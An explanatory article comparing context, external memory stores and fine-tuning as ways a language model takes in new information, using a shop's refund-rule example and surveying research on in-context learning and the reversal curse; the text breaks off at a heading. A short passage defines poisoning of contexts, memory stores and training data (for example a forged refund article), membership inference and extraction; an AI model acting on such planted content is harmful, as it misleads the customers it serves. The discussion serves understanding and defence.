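# Context, external memory and parameter updates: how the three ways a language model learns differ in persistence, privacy, poisoning and rollback

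## What are the three ways a trained language model can take in something new?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It receives a stretch of text, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind.

What a model does with its input depends on its parameters, also called weights. These are numbers that training adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training text well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

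A language model's parameters stop changing when training ends, but the people who run an assistant keep needing it to take in things its training text never contained, such as a new price list, a changed rule or one customer's allergy. They can put the information in the context, which is the text the model receives with a request. They can save it in external memory, a database outside the model from which software fetches it when it looks relevant. Or they can make a parameter update, which means training the model further so that the parameters themselves change. The choice affects how long the information lasts, which people it reaches and what work it takes to remove.

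### Parameters, context and store in one expression

The context is everything the model receives for one request. It usually opens with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from whoever built the application, followed by the conversation so far, any documents the user has pasted in, and the new question. Its size is limited. GPT-3 took 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, and many later models take more than a hundred thousand. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. A chat seems continuous only because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

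An external store is a database or a set of files outside the model. A separate program searches it and copies what it finds into the context, a step called retrieval. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard form, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For each question, a search component picked the few closest passages, and a language model wrote the answer with those passages in its context.

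All of this fits in one line:

$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid q,\, C,\, R(q, M))$$

The answer $y$ is a sample from a probability distribution. The parameters $\theta$ fix the shape of that distribution, and three things feed into it: the question $q$, the rest of the context $C$, and whatever the retrieval step $R$ brings back when it searches the store $M$ for material on $q$. (The original RAG formula is a little more involved. It computes an answer for each retrieved passage and averages them, weighted by how relevant the search component rated each passage. The simpler arrangement puts the passages straight into the context.)

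Each path changes a different symbol, $C$, $M$ or $\theta$, and the symbol determines which answers the change can affect. A new $C$ affects only the requests that include it. A new $M$ affects only the questions for which $R(q, M)$ changes; if the search returns the same passages as before, the distribution over answers stays the same. A new $\theta$ changes the function itself, so it can affect the answer to any question, including those unrelated to the new information.

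Lewis and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the store. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, and listed 82 political offices whose holder had changed in between. Then they asked the same model, with the same parameters, who held each office. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Swapping $M$ was enough to change most of the answers that the system could get right.

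### A refund period changes from 30 days to 14

Suppose an online shop fine-tuned its customer-service assistant on old support conversations that gave its return period as 30 days. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen, usually small, set of examples.) The shop now shortens the period to 14 days. A customer writes that she bought a lamp three weeks ago and would like to return it. She could have done so under the old rule, but it is now too late.

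The quickest fix is to add a line to the system prompt: "Customers may return goods within 14 days of purchase." Every customer whose request includes that prompt then gets the new rule. If the shop's phone app uses a separate prompt that nobody edited, customers there still get the old one. If an employee types the line into a single chat instead, it reaches only that customer and is gone when the chat ends. Strictly speaking, a change in the context always ends with the request. A line in the system prompt seems permanent because software adds it to every request, and it stops working as soon as someone deletes it from the template.

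Alternatively, the shop edits the refund article in the help-centre database that its assistant searches. The change then reaches customers whose questions retrieve that article. The customer with the lamp never used the word "refund", so the search might return a page about lamps instead. The model would then have to answer from its parameters, and the answer would probably still be 30 days. External memory can also be private. Many assistants come with a memory service, which is software that saves selected information from a conversation and retrieves it in later sessions. It might save the 14-day rule under one customer's account, without affecting anyone else. In both cases, the entry stays until someone edits or deletes it, or an expiry rule removes it.

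The shop can also fine-tune the model again. It writes example conversations in which the assistant gives the 14-day rule, then trains the model on them, which turns $\theta$ into a slightly different $\theta'$. OpenAI's developer guide *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* suggests starting with 50 or more examples. After the training, questions no longer need to come with text about refunds. Everyone who uses that copy of the model gets the changed parameters, even if they ask about delivery times. The change lasts until later training overwrites it or the shop restores a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved before the change. If the shop trained an adapter, a small set of parameters added alongside the frozen originals, it can undo the change by detaching the adapter, unless someone has merged the two.

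It also ends when the provider retires the base model. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI emailed developers that their fine-tuned models would run only until the company withdraws the base models. Existing customers can start new training jobs only through January 6, 2027, according to the email, which a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. A shop that had trained its refund rule into one of those models would lose the rule along with the base model, and it could not repeat the training at OpenAI after January 6, 2027.

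### Why "learning" and "memory" mislead

Researchers use both words for all three paths. Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" for a model carrying out a task after getting a few worked examples in its context, with no change to its parameters. In a footnote, they left open whether the model picks up a new task at that moment or recognises a pattern from its training. Lewis and colleagues distinguished the parameters, which they called "parametric memory", from the Wikipedia index, which they called "non-parametric memory". The glossary of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes RAG less accurately, as a way to modify "the internal knowledge" of a model without retraining. In the expression above, only $\theta$ is internal to the model, and RAG doesn't change it.

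Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, call this a category error. They propose to sort every technique by whether it changes $\theta$ or the contents of the context. They compare stored notes to a diary. Someone who has written a lesson down can use it only after opening the diary and finding the page, while someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) may store thousands of notes on its past mistakes, but its parameters are the same on the last day as on the first, which they write as $\theta_t = \theta_0$.

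You can test the distinction by removing the new text and asking again. If you delete the line from the system prompt or the article from the external store, the shop's assistant goes back to 30 days, but after fine-tuning there is no text to remove.

Some theoretical work on simplified models suggests that in-context learning amounts to gradient descent, the same procedure that training uses, carried out inside the model's computation as it processes the examples. That is a reasonable objection to withholding the name "learning" from it. Xu and colleagues answer that even then the effect disappears once the examples do. Their answer doesn't require them to understate what a frozen model can do, and they accept that it can apply a rule from its context to cases that nobody wrote down. They also say that external stores were the right choice to ship, because people can inspect them and delete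 from them.

The "not true memory" in their title is a stronger claim than the argument requires. Someone can consider a well-kept diary a good memory and still want to know whether a fact is in the diary or in their head. When an assistant replies "I'll remember that", the sentence may be true because a memory service has just saved an entry. If no such service is running, it becomes false as soon as the conversation ends. The parameters don't change in either case.

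### Two paths, three or four

Xu and colleagues count two ways rather than three. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) also counts two. It writes a model's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$ and lets experience act through the context $c$ or the weights $\theta$, with agents that retrieve notes on their past attempts placed under context. OpenAI's guide makes the same distinction by comparing the model to a student facing an exam, who can attend the classes for six months (fine-tuning) or bring the textbook into the room (prompting and RAG).

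The argument for counting only two ways, context and parameter updates, is correct about the model's computation. A retrieved passage reaches the model as text, like everything else in the context. If $C^{+}$ denotes the context with the retrieved passages included, the expression simplifies to $p_\theta(y \mid q, C^{+})$, with no separate term for external memory.

But the store persists between requests. Someone can write an entry today, and a stranger's question can retrieve it next month. The store also has its own access rights, backups and way to delete entries. Working out how long a change lasts, who can read it and how to undo it therefore requires keeping $M$ separate, as some formal treatments do. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) uses a frozen model, an external state $\Xi_t$ that grows with each event, and a function that builds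 the context from the question and that state. Apart from the letters, this is nearly the expression used here.

Other papers reach different counts because they use other criteria. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of memory: parametric, contextual, external, and a procedural or episodic kind for events and working steps that must carry over between sessions. The paper notes that the field has no consensus on whether the documents in a RAG system are external or contextual memory. Writing $M$ and $C$ separately mostly resolves the question, because a document stays in the store the whole time while a copy of it is in the context for one request.

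*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses three categories, but they differ from the ones here: nonparametric memory, parametric memory, and memory for "agent evolution", meaning stored experience that an agent uses to get better at its work. The parametric category includes the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results that the model computes from its context and keeps for reuse. That makes sense if memory is classified by whether it sits inside the model's machinery. If it is classified by what has changed, the cache belongs with the context, since $\theta$ stays the same. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a new capability either in the parameters or in the "harness", its term for the memory, skill files and interaction rules around the model.

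The three-way count leaves out the search component, $R$, which can also have parameters. Lewis and colleagues trained part of theirs, and a shop could change its assistant's answers by retraining the search while leaving $C$, $M$ and $\theta$ untouched. Xu and colleagues group a search policy that keeps learning from experience with changes to the weights, as changes in the system's adaptive state. Some methods deliberately combine the paths, for instance by training the contents of a store into the parameters.

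### Four terms for what can go wrong

Poisoning means planting content in a context, a store or a training set so that the system later behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker could plant a forged help article that promises refunds with no time limit. NIST uses the word only for attacks during training, but security practitioners now use it more widely. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP, 2026), for instance, covers the "Memory & Context Poisoning" entry in OWASP's list of top risks for AI agents. The wider sense is more useful for comparing the three paths.

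Membership inference means working out from a system's outputs whether a given record was in its context, store or training data, for example whether one customer's complaint was among the conversations the shop trained on. Extraction means getting the system to output private or protected text it holds, such as the complaint itself. Rollback means returning a context, store or model to an earlier state, as the shop would want to do if somebody had misread the memo and the new period was actually 21 days.

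For the refund rule, the three paths compare as follows.

| Path | What changes | Who is affected | What ends the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | $C$, the text sent with a request | Anyone whose request carries the new line | The end of the request, or of the chat or template that keeps resending the line |
| External memory | $M$, the entries in the store | Anyone with access to the entry whose question leads the search to it | Editing, deletion or expiry of the entry |
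| Parameter update | $\theta$, the numbers inside the model | Everyone who uses that copy of the model, on any question | Later training, a return to an earlier checkpoint, removal of an unmerged adapter, or retirement of the model |

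## How does each path turn new information into changed behaviour?

### From a line in the prompt to a different answer

Suppose the shop has added its 14-day line to the system prompt, and a customer asks whether she can still send back a lamp. The software splits the whole context into tokens, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta). Llama 2 7B, like most current language models, is a transformer, so each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP). The feed-forward part processes each token separately. Information moves between tokens only in the attention part, which is how the "14" in the prompt gets into the answer.

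Attention works by matching. For every token, the model multiplies the vector $e_i$ by three parameter matrices to get a query, a key and a value. In the notation of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), the vector of token $j$ then changes like this:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + \sum_h P_h V_h\,\mathrm{softmax}(K_h^{\top} q_{h,j})$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which perform the same operation in parallel with different matrices. For head $h$, the columns of $K_h$ and $V_h$ are the keys and values of the tokens so far, $q_{h,j}$ is the query of token $j$, and $P_h$ converts the result back into the format of $e_j$. Multiplying the keys by the query gives one match score per token, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 3, their weights are roughly 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91,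 so the head copies almost entirely from the third token's value.

The parameter matrices are the same whether the prompt gives 14 days or 30. Only the vectors they multiply differ.

A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the keys and values of the prompt stay the same as the conversation grows. Serving software saves them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In Llama 2 7B, each of the 1,024 heads produces a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for a total of 262,144 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 2,000-token system prompt takes up about a gigabyte. Deleting the cache loses no information if the text is still there, since the model can recompute the keys and values from the text.

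### Heads that copy and heads that carry a task

Researchers have worked out what some attention heads do. The best-known kind is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the context, and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

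Two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains them with the sequence ABCAB. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so the vector for C contains a trace of B. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head's query matches that trace, so the head attends to C and makes C more likely as the next token. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A model can therefore reproduce an order number that appeared only once, a few lines earlier.

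Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models they found a correlation, with the heads forming during the same short stretch of training in which the models became much better at using context.

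In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the importance of induction heads depends on how in-context learning is measured. They gave 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters ten worked examples of a task and a new case to solve. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task. Adding that output to a run without examples makes the model perform the task anyway. Some heads score highly as both types, so the experimenters removed the top induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads hurt it badly. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models.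 Many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

Later work complicates the division. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary model with models whose layers were copied during training or used several times per token. Removing induction heads reduced performance more in those models than in the ordinary one, both on worked examples and on predicting later tokens. How much a model depends on these heads therefore seems to vary with its design. The lists of heads may also be incomplete. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that five known induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of one model's ability to copy from context. Removing the larger group of heads around them eliminated nearly all of that ability, although most heads in the group had little effect individually.

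### Does the model infer a task, or does it run gradient descent?

Knowing which attention heads matter doesn't explain what the model's computation does as a whole. In one theory, the model does something equivalent to Bayesian inference, starting with expectations from training and revising them as evidence comes in.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish". According to the theory, training on coherent documents has taught the model to work out what kind of document it is reading, because that helps it predict the next word. The examples in the prompt point to a hidden concept $z$, in this case "name, then nationality", and the prediction averages over the possible concepts:

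$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid z, \text{prompt})\; p(z \mid \text{prompt})\, dz$$

As examples accumulate, $p(z \mid \text{prompt})$ concentrates on the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved this for artificial documents from hidden Markov models, simple text generators that jump at random between hidden states. The proof assumes that the concept was among those in the training data, and that each example provides enough information about it to outweigh the confusion caused by the unnatural joins between examples. They also trained small models on a synthetic dataset of this kind and found that the models could learn from examples in their context. Models trained on data without the hidden concepts largely lacked this ability.

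*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that, in toy tasks, models behaved like a Bayesian-weighted average of two predictors, one that had memorised the training tasks and one that had learned the general rule.

Real language models fit the theory in part. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers in the voice of a particular persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how often it answered the next question in that voice. They modelled the result with Bayes' rule in its logarithmic form:

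$$\log \frac{p(z \mid x)}{p(z' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(z)}{p(z')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid z)}{p(x \mid z')}$$

Here $z$ is the persona, $z'$ is any other behaviour and $x$ is the set of examples. Suppose the persona starts with a probability of 1%, and each example is three times as likely under it as under the alternative. Two examples raise the probability to 8%, four to 45% and six to 88%. The experiments found the same S-shaped curve, although in the experiments each additional example counted for somewhat less than the last. The fitted formula predicted behaviour in held-out conditions with a correlation of 0.98, which is strong evidence about the model's behaviour but doesn't establish that the model computes these quantities internally.

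Some evidence also counts against the theory. A Bayesian reasoner shouldn't change its mind in a predictable direction just by hearing its own guesses repeated. A 2024 study by Falck and colleagues found that language models broke this condition on synthetic tasks, and concluded that they are not Bayesian in general. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the condition on ordinary multiple-choice questions by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. The model's average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Settling is necessary for coherence but doesn't prove it. The Bayesian description is therefore a good approximation in some conditions and wrong in others.

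The other main theory says that the model runs gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains it, while it reads the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues showed how this could work for linear regression, where each example is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to find $W$ such that $y = Wx$. Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent on $N$ examples with learning rate $\eta$ gives the prediction

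$$\Delta W\, x_{\text{test}} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^{\top} x_{\text{test}})$$

An attention head without the softmax computes the same sum, with $x_i$ as the keys, $x_{\text{test}}$ as the query and $y_i$ as the values. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.4, gradient descent computes $\Delta W = 0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$ and predicts 6 for a new input of 3. Attention computes $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6)$, which is also 6, without changing any parameters.

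When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer of this kind on many regression tasks, its predictions almost exactly matched those from one step of gradient descent. They expected this to explain only a limited part of what real transformers do. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested LLaMa-7B, which was trained on ordinary text rather than regression problems. In-context learning and gradient descent differed in how they responded to the order of the examples and how they changed the model's output probabilities.

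More recent papers prove something more general but weaker. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that a change in the weights of the following feed-forward part can reproduce a context's effect on one token. Let $a$ be the output of attention without the context, $\delta$ the difference the context makes, and $W$ the first matrix of the feed-forward part. Then

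$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2} \quad\text{gives}\quad (W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta)$$

The model with modified weights and no context gives the same result as the model with the original weights and the context. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to current designs and tests it on Gemma 3 and Falcon, two families of downloadable models. One test prompt was a request for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. With the prompt removed and the weights modified, Gemma chose the same tokens as before, provided the arithmetic was precise enough.

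This doesn't show that either model learns by gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additive weight changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss, and that the hardware never performs these updates. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise say their proof doesn't show that the transformer runs such a learning algorithm. The better evidence for actual learning comes from Dherin and colleagues' linear regression experiment, where the implied weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from real fine-tuning. As of August 2026, *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) still described the theory as "not settled".

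The equivalent weight change depends on the token, so the experimenters had to recompute it for each one. In general, no single fixed change to the parameters has exactly the same effect as a line in the prompt. Dherin and colleagues built a fixed patch that approximated one context well, but only in a one-layer model trained on regression.

### External memory: write, index, retrieve, insert

An external store adds several steps before attention starts. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the cycle for an assistant with saved memories in two equations:

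$$M' = M \cup W(U, M), \qquad y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

$U$ is what the user sends in one session, including any attached documents. The writing step $W$ (not the weight matrix above) turns it into new entries and adds them to the store $M$. In a later session the user sends $U'$, the retrieval step $R$ selects entries from the updated store $M'$, and the model $G$ writes the answer $y$ with those entries in its context.

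If a customer says she can't have a wool blanket because she is allergic, $W$ might save "Customer is allergic to wool." The entry is usually a short summary rather than her own words, so anything it omits is unavailable later unless the system also keeps the conversation. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that summaries can lose the date or identifier that a later action needs. They also put a validation step, which they call "the missing gate", between writing an entry and organising the store.

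The union sign in the first equation means that the store only grows. If the shop's store worked that way, the new 14-day entry would sit next to the old 30-day entry, and a search could return either. Real systems therefore also need to revise, merge and delete entries. Han and colleagues name Mem0, a memory service for AI assistants, as one with explicit update operations.

Systems differ in which component decides to save an entry. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as using a tool. During the conversation, the model outputs a command to save some text, and the software carries it out. What it saves depends on the model's parameters and on everything in its context, including any instructions about memory. In the other design, a separate manager such as Mem0 reads the exchange after the assistant has answered and decides what to keep. An operator who wants fewer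 health details in the store would have to change the assistant's instructions or tool settings in the first design and the manager's in the second. The separate manager can also save nothing even though the assistant has promised to remember.

To make entries searchable, many systems use an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The index stores one vector per entry. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and ranks the entries by cosine similarity:

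$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers without clear labels, but suppose each vector has just three, which measure how much a text concerns refunds, lamps and time. The refund entry is (4, 0, 3) and a product page about lamps is (0, 1, 0). The search returns only the best match.

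| Text of the search | Vector | Refund entry | Lamp page |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How many days do I have to get a refund?" | (3, 0, 4) | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| "I bought a lamp three weeks ago. Can I send it back?" | (1, 4, 3) | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| "Return deadline for a lamp bought three weeks ago" | (4, 3, 4) | 0.87 | 0.47 |

The first wording finds the refund entry. The second is about the same rule but finds the lamp page, so the model never receives the 14-day text. The third, a search phrase that a language model could write from the customer's message before the search runs, also finds the refund entry. Returning the top two results would also work in this tiny store, but in a real one, dozens of lamp pages might rank above the refund entry.

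Similarity search is one way to implement $R$. Han and colleagues also list searching by keyword, by date and by following links in a graph of people and events. Zhang and colleagues report that the quality of the final answer depends heavily on whether the search finds the relevant passages, and that re-ranking the results with another model often helps.

Inserting the results is the simplest step. The software pastes the text of the selected entries into the context, usually under a heading or between markers. The model then computes keys and values for a retrieved sentence just as it does for a line in the system prompt.

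### Parameters: many small steps downhill

Training changes the matrices themselves. It needs a loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the model did on some example. In next-word training, the loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The training program computes the gradient $\nabla L$, which says how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it:

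$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$$

When the shop's old model starts training on the sentence "Customers may return goods within 14 days," it might predict "30" as the number with a probability of 0.90 and "14" with a probability of 0.02. The loss is $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9. At the model's output, the gradient raises the score of "14" in proportion to 0.98 (1 minus its probability) and lowers the score of "30" in proportion to 0.90. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer, passes this correction back through the network to every parameter being trained. After enough steps, "14" might have a probability of 0.90 and the loss would be about 0.1.

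The formula does not restrict the change to answers about refunds, so the developer has to protect other answers by choosing suitable data, limiting the size of the steps or training only some of the parameters.

Developers use this step in several kinds of training, which differ in their data and in where the loss comes from. Continual pretraining uses large amounts of raw text, such as the shop's entire archive of manuals and policies, and trains the model to predict every token. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of prompts and good answers, and usually calculates the loss only on the answer's tokens, so the model learns to answer customers' questions without also learning to write customers' messages.

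Reinforcement learning has no model answer to copy. The model writes its own answers $y$ to a question $x$, a grader gives each a reward $r$, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a simple form, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $b$ is a baseline, for example the average reward over several attempts at the same question. This works well when the model sometimes gets the answer right. If it says "30 days" in all eight attempts at the refund question, every attempt gets the same reward, $r - b$ is zero and the parameters don't change. The model has to produce "14 days" at least once before this method can reinforce it. A new fact that it would never guess is therefore better suited to fine-tuning on written answers.

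Training can also change how much a model uses its context. Kapl and colleagues trained small models to label images. The models could read the right label from examples in the context, or memorise it, because the labels stayed the same throughout training. They first became good at reading labels from the context, but that ability slowly declined as training continued and they memorised more labels.

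### Adapters and direct edits

Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory and produces a full new copy. Low-rank adaptation trains a small addition instead. For a parameter matrix $W$, which stays frozen, it learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the model uses

$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 of the original. The product $BA$ is the same size as $W$ and can change every entry in it, but for any input, the change to the output is always a weighted sum of the 8 columns of $B$.

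Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes about 4.2 million trained numbers. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 8 megabytes, while a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes. The shop could keep one adapter for its return rules and another for its tone, in separate small files. Merging an adapter means adding $BA$ to $W$. A rank-1 adapter would have the same form as the weight change that Dherin and colleagues derived from a context, but their weight change varies with every token, while an adapter is the same for every request.

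Researchers can also edit a fact directly. Zhang and colleagues describe research that treats the feed-forward layers like a lookup table, in which a vector for a subject retrieves a vector for what the model associates with it. The method ROME finds middle layers that matter for a given fact and makes a rank-1 change to a matrix there, so that the subject retrieves a new association. MEMIT extends this to tens of thousands of facts, and MEND trains a helper network to turn an ordinary gradient into a small, targeted edit. Zhang and colleagues also report that edits easily spread to facts nobody meant to change, particularly when made in large batches or one after another.

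### What an operator can inspect

If the shop logs its requests, it can read every word the model received for the customer with the lamp. It can check whether the 14-day line was there and whether an outdated help article contradicted it. The shop can't tell from the log why the model followed one sentence rather than another, because that depends on the attention heads.

An external store contains readable entries. The shop can search it for "30 days", see when each entry was saved and, if the software keeps such records, find the conversation it came from. The index vectors are unreadable, but the shop can rebuild them from the text. Of the memory types they compare, Han and colleagues rate external stores strongest for tracing sources, setting permissions and logging deletions, and parametric memory weakest for auditing and deletion.

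After fine-tuning, the shop can subtract the old parameters from the new ones and list every number that changed. Even a rank-8 adapter for a single matrix gives it 65,536 numbers, with no labels to show which ones affect the model's answers about the refund period. If the shop kept the training examples, it can read them to see what the model was supposed to learn, but it has to ask the model questions, including some about lamps, to find out what it did learn.

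## Does the same information teach a model the same thing by each path?

Suppose the shop has fine-tuned its model on the sentence "Lamps have a 14-day return period" until it answers questions about lamps correctly. A manager then asks it which products have a 14-day return period. The fine-tuned model might fail to answer "lamps", even though the same model could easily do so with the sentence in its context.

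Several research groups have compared the paths in controlled experiments. They invent facts that the model can't know from its original training, supply the same facts either in the context or through fine-tuning, and ask questions whose answers can be inferred from the facts but aren't stated in them.

### Facts in reverse

Berglund and colleagues, who named the problem the reversal curse, found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't supply A when asked about B. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash both in context and through fine-tuning. They used Berglund's dataset of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training data always put the name before the description for one group of celebrities, but used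 both orders for a second group. The test gave the model a description from the first group and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names.

With the entire training set in its context, the model picked the right name almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same 3,600 examples, it was almost always wrong, though guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. It did worse than guessing because fine-tuning had trained it to produce the second group's names after a description, so it rated those names highest whatever the description was. The near-zero score therefore partly reflects this bias, as well as the model's failure to link descriptions to the right names.

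Next-word training explains much of the model's failure to get from the title to the name. When the model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it predicts the title after her name, so training makes the title more likely to follow the name. It predicts her name before the title has appeared, so the loss doesn't reward predicting the name from the title. Order matters much less when the sentence is in context, because the question comes after the whole sentence and its tokens can attend to both the title and the name.

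Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by changing what the model had to predict. With ordinary next-word training, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored near 0% on reversed facts, although many other facts in its training data appeared in both directions. They then put before each sentence a copy with some words masked, so the model sometimes had to work out the name from the description. Accuracy rose to 45% on the celebrities and about 17% on comparisons between nonsense creatures. When they never masked the name, accuracy was 0%.

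Even the repaired model seems to have stored two facts instead of one. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and a linear classifier couldn't tell such a pair from a pair of unrelated facts. (A more complicated link between the two could still exist.)

Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and Lampinen and colleagues tested no other model family. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the comparison on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. To make the test fairer, they also trained the model to output names from the dataset at random, so that it had some practice giving every name, including the celebrities', as an answer. The fine-tuned model still failed at reversals.

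### Answers that combine several facts

Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger test from a real hierarchy of 110 animal and object categories. They replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They then used the renamed hierarchy to write 2,200 short articles in a vaguely Wikipedia-like style. A model that has read that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony should be able to conclude that gruds are rony.

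In-context learning did better overall, even though the context held only an eighth of the articles. Longer contexts confused the model, and the articles repeated many facts anyway. The advantage was small for rephrased facts and larger for reversals and two-step conclusions. The context barely helped with categories for which the articles gave only the parent category and the model had to infer everything else.

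Fine-tuning alone also did better than chance on reversals in this hierarchy, so the reversal curse is not absolute. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" from other training sentences, such as one saying that eagles have wings. An isolated fact about a celebrity has no related sentences that would support such an inference. The shop's refund rule is probably between these two cases, because the shop's old support conversations mention refunds, lamps and deadlines together in many ways.

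On isolated nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", in-context learning beat fine-tuning by less than it had on the celebrity test. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense words were the cause, so they replaced the names in the celebrity test with nonsense, and in-context accuracy dropped considerably. Invented words keep the model's prior knowledge out of the experiment, but they may understate how well a model learns from context with ordinary words. Model size also matters. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on some tests with the material in context than after plain fine-tuning.

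Other work finds the same difficulty in combining facts from the parameters. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models of the GPT-2 design with 124 to 774 million parameters correctly answered 93% to 94% of questions about single facts but only 1% of questions that required two of those facts. The larger models did no better. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers mean little for a large assistant. One possible reason for the difficulty, according to the research overview in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), is that models often find the item that links the two facts but don't use it in their later layers. For instance, a model might get from a customer's product to its category but not from the category to its return period.

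### Writing the consequences down

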